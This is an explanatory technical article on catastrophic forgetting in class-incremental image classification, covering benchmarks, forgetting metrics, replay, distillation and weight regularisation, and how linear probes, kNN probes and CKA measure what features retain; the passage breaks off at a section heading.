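# Catastrophic forgetting in class-incremental learning, and how semi-supervised and contrastive methods reduce it

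## Class-incremental learning and the forgetting it causes

Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid loss of what a neural network has learned when it trains on new data without further training on the old. This loss is especially severe in class-incremental learning, where an image classifier learns a few classes at a time, from data that contain only those classes, and must then sort test images among all the classes learned so far. Each step is called a task.

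The usual benchmark is CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images. In *Class-incremental learning* (2020), Masana, Liu and colleagues divided the classes into ten tasks of ten and trained a ResNet-32, a small convolutional network, on the tasks in order. All training images had labels, the network started from random weights and kept no old images, and the test did not reveal which task an image came from. Researchers call this procedure, which includes no protection against forgetting, fine-tuning. The network's test accuracy was 80.7% after the first task, 27.9% over thirty classes after the third, and 7.9% over all hundred after the tenth.

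A classifier that got every image from the last ten classes right and every other image wrong would score 10%, so the final figure hints at which classes the network still recognizes. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the breakdown for a similar ten-task run, again with no stored images and no task identity at test time, but with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. It ended at 90.60% on the newest task and 0.00% on the nine earlier ones, or 9.06% overall. The classes themselves are learnable, since in *iCaRL* (2016), which set the pattern for these tests, the network that collapsed under fine-tuning reached 68.6% after joint training on all the data at once.

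### Encoder and classifier head

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder $f$ turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $z = f(x)$, a list of 64 numbers in a ResNet-32. The classifier head is a single linear layer that holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. It computes a score $o_k = w_k \cdot z$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(o_k)}{\sum_j \exp(o_j)}$$

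Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class $y$. When a new task arrives, the head gains a weight vector for each new class, and the old and new classes share one encoder.

A model can stop predicting old classes even though its features still separate them. In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) distinguish forgetting at the output from feature forgetting. They measure feature forgetting by fitting a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, to the frozen features. A kNN probe instead classifies each image by a vote among the labelled images with the nearest features.

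### The discovery of forgetting

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that learning a new task would only mildly harm a network's performance on older ones, because the effects of the many small weight changes might mostly cancel out. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed otherwise in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 "ones" addition facts (1 + 1, 2 + 1 and so on) until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on 17 "twos" facts. One round of training on the twos ruined its answers to the ones. Its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 also got worse at first, even though those facts were in both sets.

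McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment copied a study of human memory in which people learned one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one. After the amount of practice on the second list that left people half right on the first, the network's accuracy on the first list was close to zero. It learned both lists without trouble when the pairs were mixed together. McCloskey and Cohen tried other network sizes and learning rates, and froze some of the connections, but the results were unsatisfactory. In 1990, Roger Ratcliff found the same forgetting in models of recognition memory, writing that "well-learned information is forgotten rapidly as new information is learned". Adding hidden units did not help.

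Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that a network that can learn both tasks from mixed data has enough capacity for both, so the forgetting must come from the order of the data. Each update fits the weights to the current images, and nothing keeps them suited to the old ones. Freezing the weights would stop the drift, but a frozen network learns nothing. This tension is called the stability-plasticity dilemma, where stability is the ability to keep old knowledge and plasticity is the ability to take in new knowledge. Mean accuracy does not show which ability a network lacks, because a network that scores 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one has the same mean as a network with the scores reversed.

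### Three settings of increasing difficulty

The amount of forgetting measured depends on what the test requires. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings by what the network must infer at test time.

In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same but the conditions change, as when a driving system trained in sunshine meets rain, and the network is not told about the change. In task-incremental learning, the network is told at test time which task an image belongs to. If it has learned cats and dogs, then cows and horses, it only has to choose within the right pair. In class-incremental learning, it is not told the task and must choose among all four animals.

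A class-incremental classifier must choose among all the classes it has seen, even though it learned them in separate tasks. Suppose it learns cats and dogs first, then cows and horses. The loss first rewards any feature that separates cats from dogs, and later any feature that separates cows from horses. No training step compares a cat with a cow, so the encoder isn't trained to find features that distinguish them, and the head isn't trained to place a boundary between them. Masana and colleagues call this inter-task confusion. Training also doesn't put the cat and cow scores on a common scale, and in practice the most recent classes tend to get the highest scores.

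Telling the network which task each test image belongs to removes both difficulties and raises accuracy substantially. Masana and colleagues tested fine-tuning with and without this information on ten-task CIFAR-100, storing no images and holding the head's weights for old classes fixed. Final accuracy was 38.3% with it (task-incremental) and 10.1% without it (class-incremental). Accuracy of 38.3% is still low for a choice among only ten classes, so much of the damage must have a cause other than the missing task identity.

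Benchmarks differ in their dataset and in how they divide the classes among tasks. Besides CIFAR-100, the common datasets are Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes, 64×64-pixel images), the full ImageNet with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, and a 100-class subset of it. Some studies divide the classes equally among the tasks. Others put half of them in the first task and spread the rest over the later ones, which gives the encoder more classes to learn from at the start and makes accuracy depend more on remembering old classes. Accuracies from these two protocols are not comparable, even on the same dataset. *Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a convention for the class order, in which researchers shuffle the classes with the random seed 1993, as in the *iCaRL* experiments.

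### Measuring accuracy and forgetting

Let $a_{t,j}$ be the accuracy on the test images of task $j$ after training on task $t$, and let $A_t$ be the accuracy over all classes seen by then. If the tasks are of equal size, $A_t$ is the mean of $a_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,t}$. For a sequence of $T$ tasks, the two standard summaries are

$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t, \qquad \text{last accuracy} = A_T .$$

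Forgetting compares a task's best past accuracy with its final one, a definition that goes back to *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018):

$$F_j = \max\left(a_{j,j},\; a_{j+1,j},\; \dots,\; a_{T-1,j}\right) - a_{T,j}$$

Papers usually report the mean of $F_j$ over every task except the last, because the model has had no time to forget that one. A hypothetical run with three equally sized tasks shows how the numbers relate.

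| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | All classes so far ($A_t$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 90 | | | 90 |
| After task 2 | 50 | 80 | | 65 |
| After task 3 | 20 | 40 | 90 | 50 |

Last accuracy is 50%. Average accuracy is (90 + 65 + 50) / 3, or about 68.3%. Task 1 has lost 90 − 20 = 70 points and task 2 has lost 80 − 40 = 40, so mean forgetting is 55 points.

Average accuracy tends to be higher than last accuracy because it gives the easy early stages full weight. In the ten-task CIFAR-100 comparison by Zhou and colleagues, a ResNet-32 fine-tuned without stored images had an average accuracy of 26.25% and a last accuracy of 9.09%. Masana and colleagues use "average accuracy" differently, to mean $A_t$, the mean accuracy over tasks at a single point in training.

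The forgetting score has a deeper flaw in the class-incremental setting, where it also counts the added difficulty of choosing among more classes. In the invented run, the network chose among three times as many classes after task 3 as after task 1. Suppose joint training on all three tasks would have scored 75% on the classes of task 1. Then 15 of the 70 lost points come from the larger number of classes, and only 55 from the order of training. For this reason, Masana and colleagues preferred accuracy as their main measure. *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (2021) goes further and calls the classic score inapplicable here. It instead uses cumulative accuracy, which tracks a fixed group of early tasks as training proceeds. In its CIFAR-100 experiments with ten and twenty tasks, cumulative accuracy stayed fairly level while overall accuracy fell considerably.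 This suggests that much of the forgetting measured by the classic score was due to the growing number of classes.

### Replay, distillation and weight regularisation

Replay keeps a small store of old images, the replay buffer, and mixes them into later training. The loss becomes a weighted sum of the loss on the buffer and the loss on the new data, often in equal parts. Cats and cows now appear in the same training run, so the network can learn to tell them apart. *iCaRL* made the approach standard. It stores images whose mean feature vector is close to the mean of their whole class and adds a distillation loss. At test time it replaces the head with a nearest class mean classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average feature vector is closest. With 2,000 stored images on ten-task CIFAR-100, Zhou and colleagues measured a last accuracy of 41.01% for plain replay and 49.52%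 for *iCaRL*. With 7,431 images the scores rose to 55.61% and 58.52%, so *iCaRL*'s additions help more when the buffer is small. Replay does not reduce forgetting equally for all classes. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, stored the same number of images for every old class and still found that some classes were forgotten far more than others at every step. In 12% of steps, the worst-hit class was heavily forgotten while the best-preserved one scored slightly higher than when the network first learned it.

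Distillation trains the current model to reproduce the outputs or features of an earlier copy. Learning without Forgetting, which Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem introduced for the task-incremental setting, needs no old images at all. It feeds each new image to both the frozen copy and the current network, and penalises the difference between their predictions for the old classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = -\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{old}} \pi_k^{\text{copy}}(x)\,\log \pi_k^{\text{current}}(x)$$

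Here $\pi_k$ is the probability of class $k$ after dividing all scores by a constant, the temperature, which keeps one class from taking nearly all the probability. The new network is thus trained on a picture of a cow to reproduce the cat and dog probabilities that the old network assigned to that picture. The method relies on new images resembling old ones closely enough to activate the same features. Without storing any images, it raised last accuracy from 9.09% to 23.25% in Zhou and colleagues' ten-task comparison.

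Weight regularisation acts on the weights and leaves the outputs alone. Elastic weight consolidation, published by James Kirkpatrick and colleagues in 2017, adds the penalty

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{*}$ its value at the end of the previous task, and $\Omega_i$ an estimate of its importance. The estimate comes from the Fisher information: roughly, how sharply the old task's predictions respond to a small change in that weight. Important weights become stiff and the others stay free to move.

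In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues tested all three ideas in the three settings on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. They used every label and convolutional layers that were pretrained on CIFAR-10 and kept frozen. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Stored images per class | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
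| Elastic weight consolidation | 0 | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0 | 78.59 | 29.45 | 25.57 |
| Replay | 100 | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| Joint training | all | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

Elastic weight consolidation comes within three points of joint training when the model is told which task each input belongs to, but does almost nothing without that information. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest this is because preserving the boundary between cats and dogs, however faithfully, does not create one between cats and cows. Replay lets the model compare cats with cows during training, and nearest class mean compares them at test time.

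Newer methods have narrowed but not closed the gap to joint training. On CIFAR-100, with fifty classes in the first task and ten smaller tasks after it, *REDAR* (2026) averaged 61.53% accuracy, against 72.87% for joint training. Starting from a strong pre-trained encoder raises accuracy more than any of these losses. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, L2P, built on a large network pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, reached 83.39% after the ten equal tasks with no stored images, though that network had much less left to learn.

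### Contrastive losses and unlabelled images

Cross-entropy trains a network through a classification head with one weight vector per class. A contrastive loss acts directly on the features, pulling those of matching images together and pushing others apart. The best-known version is the form of InfoNCE used in SimCLR, a method Ting Chen and colleagues published in 2020.

SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, mirroring and changes of colour. These copies are augmented views. Two views of one photograph form a positive pair, and for either of them the other $2N - 2$ views in the batch are negatives. Each view passes through the encoder and then through a projector, a small network that maps the features to a vector $z$ used only in the loss. For a view $i$ whose partner is $j$, the loss is

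$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The expression is a cross-entropy in disguise: the network has to pick out the partner from all the other views.

A batch of two images gives each view one positive and two negatives. With $\tau = 0.5$, a similarity of 0.9 to the partner, and similarities of 0.1 and −0.2 to the negatives, the fraction is about 0.76 and the loss is 0.27. If the closer negative's similarity rises to 0.8, the fraction falls to 0.52 and the loss rises to 0.66. The gradient is strongest for negatives that resemble the view, and a lower temperature concentrates it further on them.

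After training, people usually discard the projector and use the encoder's features. The loss rewards vectors that don't change with cropping or colour, but colour may be what distinguishes two kinds of flower, and the layer before the projector keeps more colour information. Some related methods use no negatives and prevent the features from collapsing to a single point in other ways. Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues (2026) count BYOL and Barlow Twins among these methods in *Lifelong Representations*.

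SimCLR is a self-supervised method. It learns features from images alone, and labels are used only afterwards, to fit a classifier to those features. Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled and many unlabelled examples during training. On CIFAR-100, it might use labels for 25 of a class's 500 training images and train on the other 475 without them, for instance with pseudo-labels, which are the model's own guesses at the missing labels. The two approaches can be combined, for example by applying a contrastive loss to the unlabelled images during semi-supervised training. Papers abbreviate both as SSL, so an accuracy reported for "SSL" is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels the network saw and when.

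## Linear probes and nearest-neighbour tests of what the features retain

A self-supervised network has no classifier head, so it has no accuracy on old classes until someone fits a classifier to its features. A supervised network has a head, but the head's accuracy can be misleading because it can fall whenever the features change, even if the change destroys no information.

Suppose an encoder has two features, the first large for cats and the second large for dogs, and its head has weights (1, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for dog. A cat with features (3, 1) scores 3 for cat and 1 for dog. If training on a later task swaps the two features, the same cat has features (1, 3), and the head labels it a dog. Accuracy on the old task drops from 100% to 0%, but swapping the two weight vectors would restore it to 100%. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*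 (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for any permutation of the features, concluding that the usual accuracy score does not distinguish a harmless rearrangement from a real loss.

Real training also moves features, though never in so neat a swap. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) followed the features of networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet in ten tasks and applied a linear transformation to undo some of the drift. Class probes scored higher after the correction in every case, so part of the information had moved rather than been lost.

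### Fitting a linear probe

Fitting and testing a linear probe takes four steps:

1. Freeze the encoder as it stands after task $t$.
2. Run the labelled training images of the chosen classes through it and store their feature vectors.
3. Train a new linear layer on the stored vectors with the cross-entropy loss.
4. Measure the new layer's accuracy on test images of the same classes.

The third step takes little computation when the vectors are stored, because the encoder runs only once per image. Some recipes crop the images at random while the probe trains, so they must run the encoder again in every pass.

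Write $\mathrm{LP}_{t,j}$ for the probe's accuracy on task $j$ with the encoder from after task $t$. In a sequence of $T$ tasks, the feature forgetting of task $j$ is

$$\mathrm{LP}_{j,j} - \mathrm{LP}_{T,j}$$

Suppose the network's accuracy on task 1 falls from 85% to 20% over the sequence, while the probe's falls from 86% to 70%. Output forgetting is then 65 points and feature forgetting is 16. A new head would recover 50 of the lost points.

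The probe should be the best linear classifier that the features allow, but in practice it depends on the optimiser. Davari and colleagues trained theirs for 20 epochs on CIFAR-100, and Hess and colleagues trained for 100 with a different optimiser. In *Improving Representational Continuity with Supervised Continued Pretraining*, Sun, Madaan and colleagues (2023) got a better probe from a standard logistic-regression solver, run with 100 regularisation strengths, than from 25 epochs of stochastic gradient descent. If a probe is poorly fitted, part of what looks like feature forgetting is the probe's error.

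The scale of the features matters too, since a learning rate that suits one encoder can be far too small for another whose features are ten times smaller. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) standardises the features before training the probe, so that one learning rate works for every model. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) instead tries 13 learning rates in its transfer tests and reports the best test accuracy for each dataset, which biases the scores upwards. It uses two other probe recipes on ImageNet and its 100-class subset.

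The result also depends on which layer is probed. Papers usually use the encoder's last layer, before any projector. For vision transformers, some concatenate the outputs of the last four layers, which gives the probe more features. Earlier layers can retain old tasks better than the last one. *Improving Continual Learning Performance and Efficiency with Auxiliary Classifiers* (2024) attached small classifiers to intermediate layers and trained them alongside the network without letting them alter it. Under fine-tuning, an intermediate classifier had the highest accuracy on every task except the newest, with no task identity given at test time.

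The third choice is the amount of labelled data. A ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so a linear layer over 100 classes has 51,200 weights. The full CIFAR-100 training set provides 50,000 labelled images to fit them, but five images per class provide only 500, and the probe may then fail to find a linear boundary between classes even if one exists. Evaluations with few labels typically use 1% or 10% of the training set, according to *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024).

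### Nearest neighbours and class means

A kNN probe has no weights to train. In the weighted version of its vote, a neighbour with cosine similarity $s_i$ votes for its own class with weight $\exp(s_i/\tau)$, so class $c$ receives

$$\text{score}_c = \sum_{i \in N_k(x)} \mathbb{1}[y_i = c]\,\exp(s_i/\tau)$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ labelled images most similar to the test image $x$, $y_i$ is the label of neighbour $i$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when that label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much closeness counts. Suppose an image has three neighbours, one of class A and two of class B. The table gives each vote as a multiple of A's vote, since only the ratios matter.

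| Neighbour | Similarity | Vote at $\tau = 0.07$ | Vote at $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Total for B | | 0.42 | 1.61 |

At a temperature of 0.07, the single close neighbour outweighs the others, so the predicted label is A. At 0.5, the votes have nearly equal weight, so the prediction is the majority label, B. The prediction changes at a temperature of about 0.16.

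Papers use different settings for the nearest-neighbour test. *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) used 200 neighbours and a temperature of 0.1 on ImageNet, while *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) used 50 neighbours at the same temperature. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* took a plain majority vote with 10 and with 20 neighbours and reported the better result. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* held out a fifth of the labelled training images to choose its settings, so it did not use test labels to choose them.

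The nearest class mean classifier, which *iCaRL* uses in place of a head, needs only the average feature vector of each class, taken over its labelled images $S_c$:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{x \in S_c} f(x), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\min_c \lVert f(x) - \mu_c \rVert$$

The squared distance from a feature vector $z$ to the mean $\mu_c$ of class $c$ expands to $\lVert z \rVert^2 - 2\mu_c \cdot z + \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$. The first term is the same for every class, so the closest mean is the one with the largest $\mu_c \cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$. Choosing the nearest mean is therefore a linear classifier whose weights are the class means, so the classifier itself needs no training.

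The class means go out of date when the encoder changes, so they have to be recomputed from old images after each task. Davari and colleagues did this with only five images per class, which the network never trained on, in a ten-task CIFAR-100 run with a supervised contrastive loss. With the task identity given at test time, classification by class means reached an average accuracy of 53.9% over the ten tasks. A linear probe trained on all 500 labelled images per class reached 74.0% in the same set-up. The two tests differ in the classifier as well as the number of labels, but the 53.9% badly underestimates the quality of the features.

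### Which classes the probe covers

Papers report "probe accuracy" for three different tests, and the differences are easy to miss.

A within-task probe covers only the classes of one old task. Davari and colleagues and Hess and colleagues both use it. Hess and colleagues split MiniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, into 20 tasks and fit a probe to the five classes of one task. They leave out the other classes so that the growing number of classes does not count as forgetting.

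A seen-class probe covers all the classes the network has trained on so far. *Self-Supervised Class Incremental Learning* (Ni, Tang and Zhuang, 2021) defines such a test, and *Balancing the Causal Effects in Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) applies one to copies of a network saved at each stage of training.

An unseen-class probe tests the features on classes the network never trained on. Hess and colleagues hold back one of their 20 tasks for it. A rising score means the features are becoming more useful in general, but it is weak evidence about the old classes.

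Only the seen-class probe, which covers every class learned so far, matches how a class-incremental model is used. Suppose an encoder learns cats and dogs, then cows and horses, and ends up giving cats the same features as cows, and dogs the same features as horses. A within-task probe for cats and dogs scores 100%, as does one for cows and horses. A probe over all four animals scores 50%, because it cannot distinguish cats from cows or dogs from horses.

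Some studies fit one probe to the whole dataset after every task, so its score covers both seen and unseen classes until the last task. *Towards More Objective Evaluation of Class Incremental Learning* (Cha, Kwak and colleagues, 2022) does this on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, split into ten tasks. After the first task, when the fine-tuned network had learned ten classes, the probe scored 33.12% over all hundred. Those ten classes can account for at most 10 points, so most of the score must come from classes the network had never seen. After the last task, the network has seen every class, so the whole-dataset score can serve as a seen-class score.

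### How far the probes agree

To show what probes can add, the table gives the final accuracies from Cha and colleagues, in per cent over all 100 classes. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained with full labels, and every method except joint training used a replay buffer. The networks did not receive the task identity at test time. BiC adds distillation and corrects the scores of the new classes after training, while PODNet and AFC penalise changes in the features.

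| Method | Network's own accuracy | Linear probe | kNN probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with replay | 37.20 | 56.08 | 52.04 |
| BiC | 44.60 | 61.58 | 56.36 |
| PODNet | 50.70 | 53.42 | 40.26 |
| AFC | 54.90 | 55.68 | 49.33 |
| Joint training | 75.56 | 74.28 | 69.62 |

With each method's own classifier, AFC is the most accurate of the four sequential methods and fine-tuning with replay is the least accurate. Their linear probes differ by less than half a point, so AFC's advantage comes almost entirely from a better classifier, and its encoder is no better than that of fine-tuning with replay, the simplest method. Training a new linear layer on the features from fine-tuning with replay raises accuracy by about 19 points, but this is still about 18 points below a linear probe on the features from joint training. BiC has the best features of the four, though two of the other methods are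 more accurate with their own classifiers.

The kNN probe scores lower than the linear probe in every row. A linear probe can learn to ignore features unrelated to the classes, such as background colour, whereas kNN counts every feature in the similarity. The gap is about 4 points for fine-tuning with replay and 13 for PODNet, so PODNet's features look slightly worse than fine-tuning's under the linear probe and much worse under kNN.

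Similar gaps between linear-probe and kNN scores appear without any sequence of tasks. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) reports both scores for self-supervised networks trained for 300 epochs on all of ImageNet. DINO, a self-supervised method without negatives, scored 75.48% by linear probe and 72.62% by kNN with a small vision transformer, and 75.25% and 69.53% with a ResNet-50. SimSiam, which also uses no negatives, scored 70.35% and 61.40% with a ResNet-50. The gap ranges from about 3 to 9 points, depending on the method and the network.

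A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier sometimes beats a linear probe on the same features. For example, suppose a single feature places dogs at −1 and +1, because there are two equally common kinds, and cats at 0. No single threshold separates the classes, and both class means are 0, so a linear probe and a nearest-class-mean classifier both fail, while kNN classifies every animal correctly. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) found cases on medical images where kNN beat a trained linear classifier, though it does not attribute them to this cause.

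The training objective can favour one test over another. Masip and colleagues note that features from SwAV, a self-supervised method that sorts images into learned clusters, behave differently under kNN and linear probes in continual learning. On ordinary ImageNet training, *Learning by Sorting* (2023) beat SwAV by 0.4 points with a linear probe and 2.3 points with kNN. The paper's explanation is that training the linear layer makes up for fine detail missing from the local neighbourhoods.

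Masked image modelling, which hides parts of an image and trains the network to reconstruct them, makes the problem worse because its features can be useful without being linearly separable. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) cites the masked-autoencoder paper's argument that linear-probe accuracy does not correlate with accuracy after retraining all of a network's weights. *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023) notes that work on generative methods such as these mostly reports accuracy after retraining the whole network, while work on contrastive and related methods mostly reports linear probes. Published scores from the two families are therefore often not directly comparable.

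Sun and colleagues tested how the choice of probe affects the ranking of continual-learning methods. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks and CIFAR-100 split into twenty, then probed each task separately with 10% of its labels. One probe retrained the whole network, including the encoder, on those labelled images. (Papers also call this fine-tuning, but here that word means unprotected training on new tasks.) The scores are percentages averaged over the two datasets.

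| Training method | kNN | Linear probe | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 77.64 | 88.30 | 93.46 |
| Weight regularisation (SI) | 85.87 | 90.91 | 91.05 |
| Replay with distillation (DER) | 84.78 | 90.68 | 93.26 |
| Self-supervised training (UCL) | 82.45 | 88.21 | 87.06 |

Weight regularisation beats fine-tuning by 8 points under kNN evaluation but trails it by 2 points after retraining. Retraining changes the encoder, so the score reflects how quickly a network can relearn a task as well as how much it retained. Retraining is therefore a fair test for someone who will have labels from the old tasks, but a poor test of forgetting. The self-supervised network is the only one that does worse after retraining than with a linear probe.

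More recent evidence suggests that kNN and linear probes tend to agree when the differences being measured are large. *Less Is More* (2026) compared ways of selecting satellite images for self-supervised training. Both probes ranked every selected subset above the full archive, though the order among the subsets was less stable. Hess and colleagues also found similar results with the two probes in their continual learning experiments. When two methods are a few points apart, the choice of probe may decide which one ranks higher.

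### Centred kernel alignment

Another way to study the features is to skip classification and measure how much they have changed. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two encoders on the same $m$ images. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two tables of features, with one row per image and one column per feature, after subtracting each column's mean. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

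where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the two sets of features are the same up to a rotation, a reflection and an overall change of scale. Swapping the cat and dog features leaves CKA at 1, so it avoids the mistake that the old head makes.

CKA can also give the same score whether or not information has been lost. Suppose an encoder has two uncorrelated features with equal variance. If later training makes the first feature ten times larger, no information is lost, because a linear probe can shrink the matching weight to compensate. CKA between the old and new features is 0.71. If later training instead erases the second feature, CKA is again 0.71.

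The same confusion arises in real networks. Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 in two tasks and fitted within-task probes to each block before and after the second task. They compared the results with CKA values that Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues had published for the same set-up. In the last block, probe accuracy on the first task fell only from 85.82% to 80.10%, although the CKA of 0.22 looks like near-total loss. One block earlier, CKA was 0.31 and probe accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

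High CKA doesn't guarantee good features either, because it shows only that the features changed little, and a change can make features better or worse. Cha and colleagues found that PODNet's features stayed very similar from task to task, yet it had the worst probe scores in their table. Its encoder was stable partly because it had learned little from the later tasks.

### What probe accuracy cannot show

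A probe needs labelled images of the old classes, which the learner no longer has. Marczak, Cygert and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Supervision for Continual Representation Learning*, state that they use old data to build their kNN and nearest class mean classifiers, and that their work is therefore not class-incremental learning. In Cha and colleagues' table, a probe on the features of a network fine-tuned with replay reaches 56% accuracy, while the network's own predictions are 37% accurate. The learner cannot use the extra information in the features without the old data.

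The probe's score is only an estimate of the upper limit on what the network could achieve, although Ni and colleagues and *Balancing the Causal Effects in Class-Incremental Learning* call it the limit itself. In Cha and colleagues' table, the jointly trained network scored 75.56% with its own head but 74.28% with a probe, a new linear layer on the same frozen encoder.

Not all of a probe's accuracy on an old task reflects what the network retained from it. Marczak and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then on CIFAR-100, with all labels and no replay buffer. A kNN probe on the ten CIFAR-10 classes scored 93.7% after the first dataset and 81.3% after the second. A network trained only on CIFAR-100 scored 79.4% on the same test, so having seen CIFAR-10 accounts for at most about 2 points of the 81.3%. The rest came from features that can be learned from either dataset. Hess and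 colleagues address this problem with relative forgetting, which divides the accuracy lost on a task by the accuracy gained when the network learned it.

*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) acknowledges that a successful probe does not by itself prove that task knowledge remains. As further checks, it uses saved copies of the network from earlier in training and measures how much performance returns after the classifier is reset.

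Part of the gap between a probe's score and that of joint training also comes from never training on all the data together, so preventing all forgetting would not close it. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-observation*, divided datasets at random into four equal parts and trained on them in turn, so the kind of data never changed. They saved a copy of the encoder after each part and fitted one linear probe to the combined features of all the copies. This combination cannot forget, because it keeps every earlier encoder, but it still scored below a network that trained at each stage on all the data so far.

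There is no agreed protocol for these tests. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) calls the concept of representation forgetting "not yet well-established in the literature" and lists several competing measures. Masip and colleagues, surveying continual self-supervised learning in 2026, found that differences in tasks and probes often make results impossible to compare. Probe scores are safest to compare within the same paper, when the classes, labelled images and classifier are the same.

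## How new classes displace old ones in the classifier and in the features

Training on a new class changes the classifier head and the encoder at the same time. The changes to the head are easier to follow because a gradient step on a single linear layer can be worked out in a few lines of arithmetic.

### One gradient step on the head

Suppose a network has learned classes A and B and now sees its first image of class C. The head scores the image 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.5 for C, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of class $k$ is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one:

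$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

A step with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta\,(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y])\,z$ from the weight vector $w_k$, where $z$ is the image's feature vector. The image's score for class $k$ therefore changes by $-\eta\,(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y])\,\lVert z \rVert^2$. The table uses $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lVert z \rVert^2 = 4$.

| Class | Score before | Gradient | Score after |
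|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.629 | 1.75 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.231 | 0.91 |
| C (correct) | 0.5 | −0.860 | 0.84 |

The three changes always add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The old classes together lose as much score as the new class gains, and the old class that the network most confused with the new one loses the most.

The step also changes the scores of images that weren't used to compute it. For an old image with features $z'$, the score for class $k$ changes by $-\eta\,(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y])\,(z \cdot z')$, with the dot product of the two feature vectors replacing the squared length. An old image with identical features gets exactly the shift in the table. If an old image of class A has a dot product of 3 with the new one, its score falls by 0.19 on class A and rises by 0.26 on class C, so its margin shrinks by 0.45. An old image with features at right angles to the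 new one keeps its scores.

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu turned this into a general bound. If the encoder stays fixed and only the last layer trains on the second task, the change in an old image's scores is at most the product of the learning rate, the length of the vector of its overlaps with the new images, and the length of the vector of loss gradients. Forgetting in this model therefore requires overlap, but overlap isn't sufficient, since a second task identical to the first overlaps completely and does no harm. Forgetting should therefore be worst for tasks of intermediate similarity. They tested this on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes by blending the second task's images and labels with those of the first in varying proportions, and an intermediate blend caused the most forgetting.

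### From single steps to a bias towards recent classes

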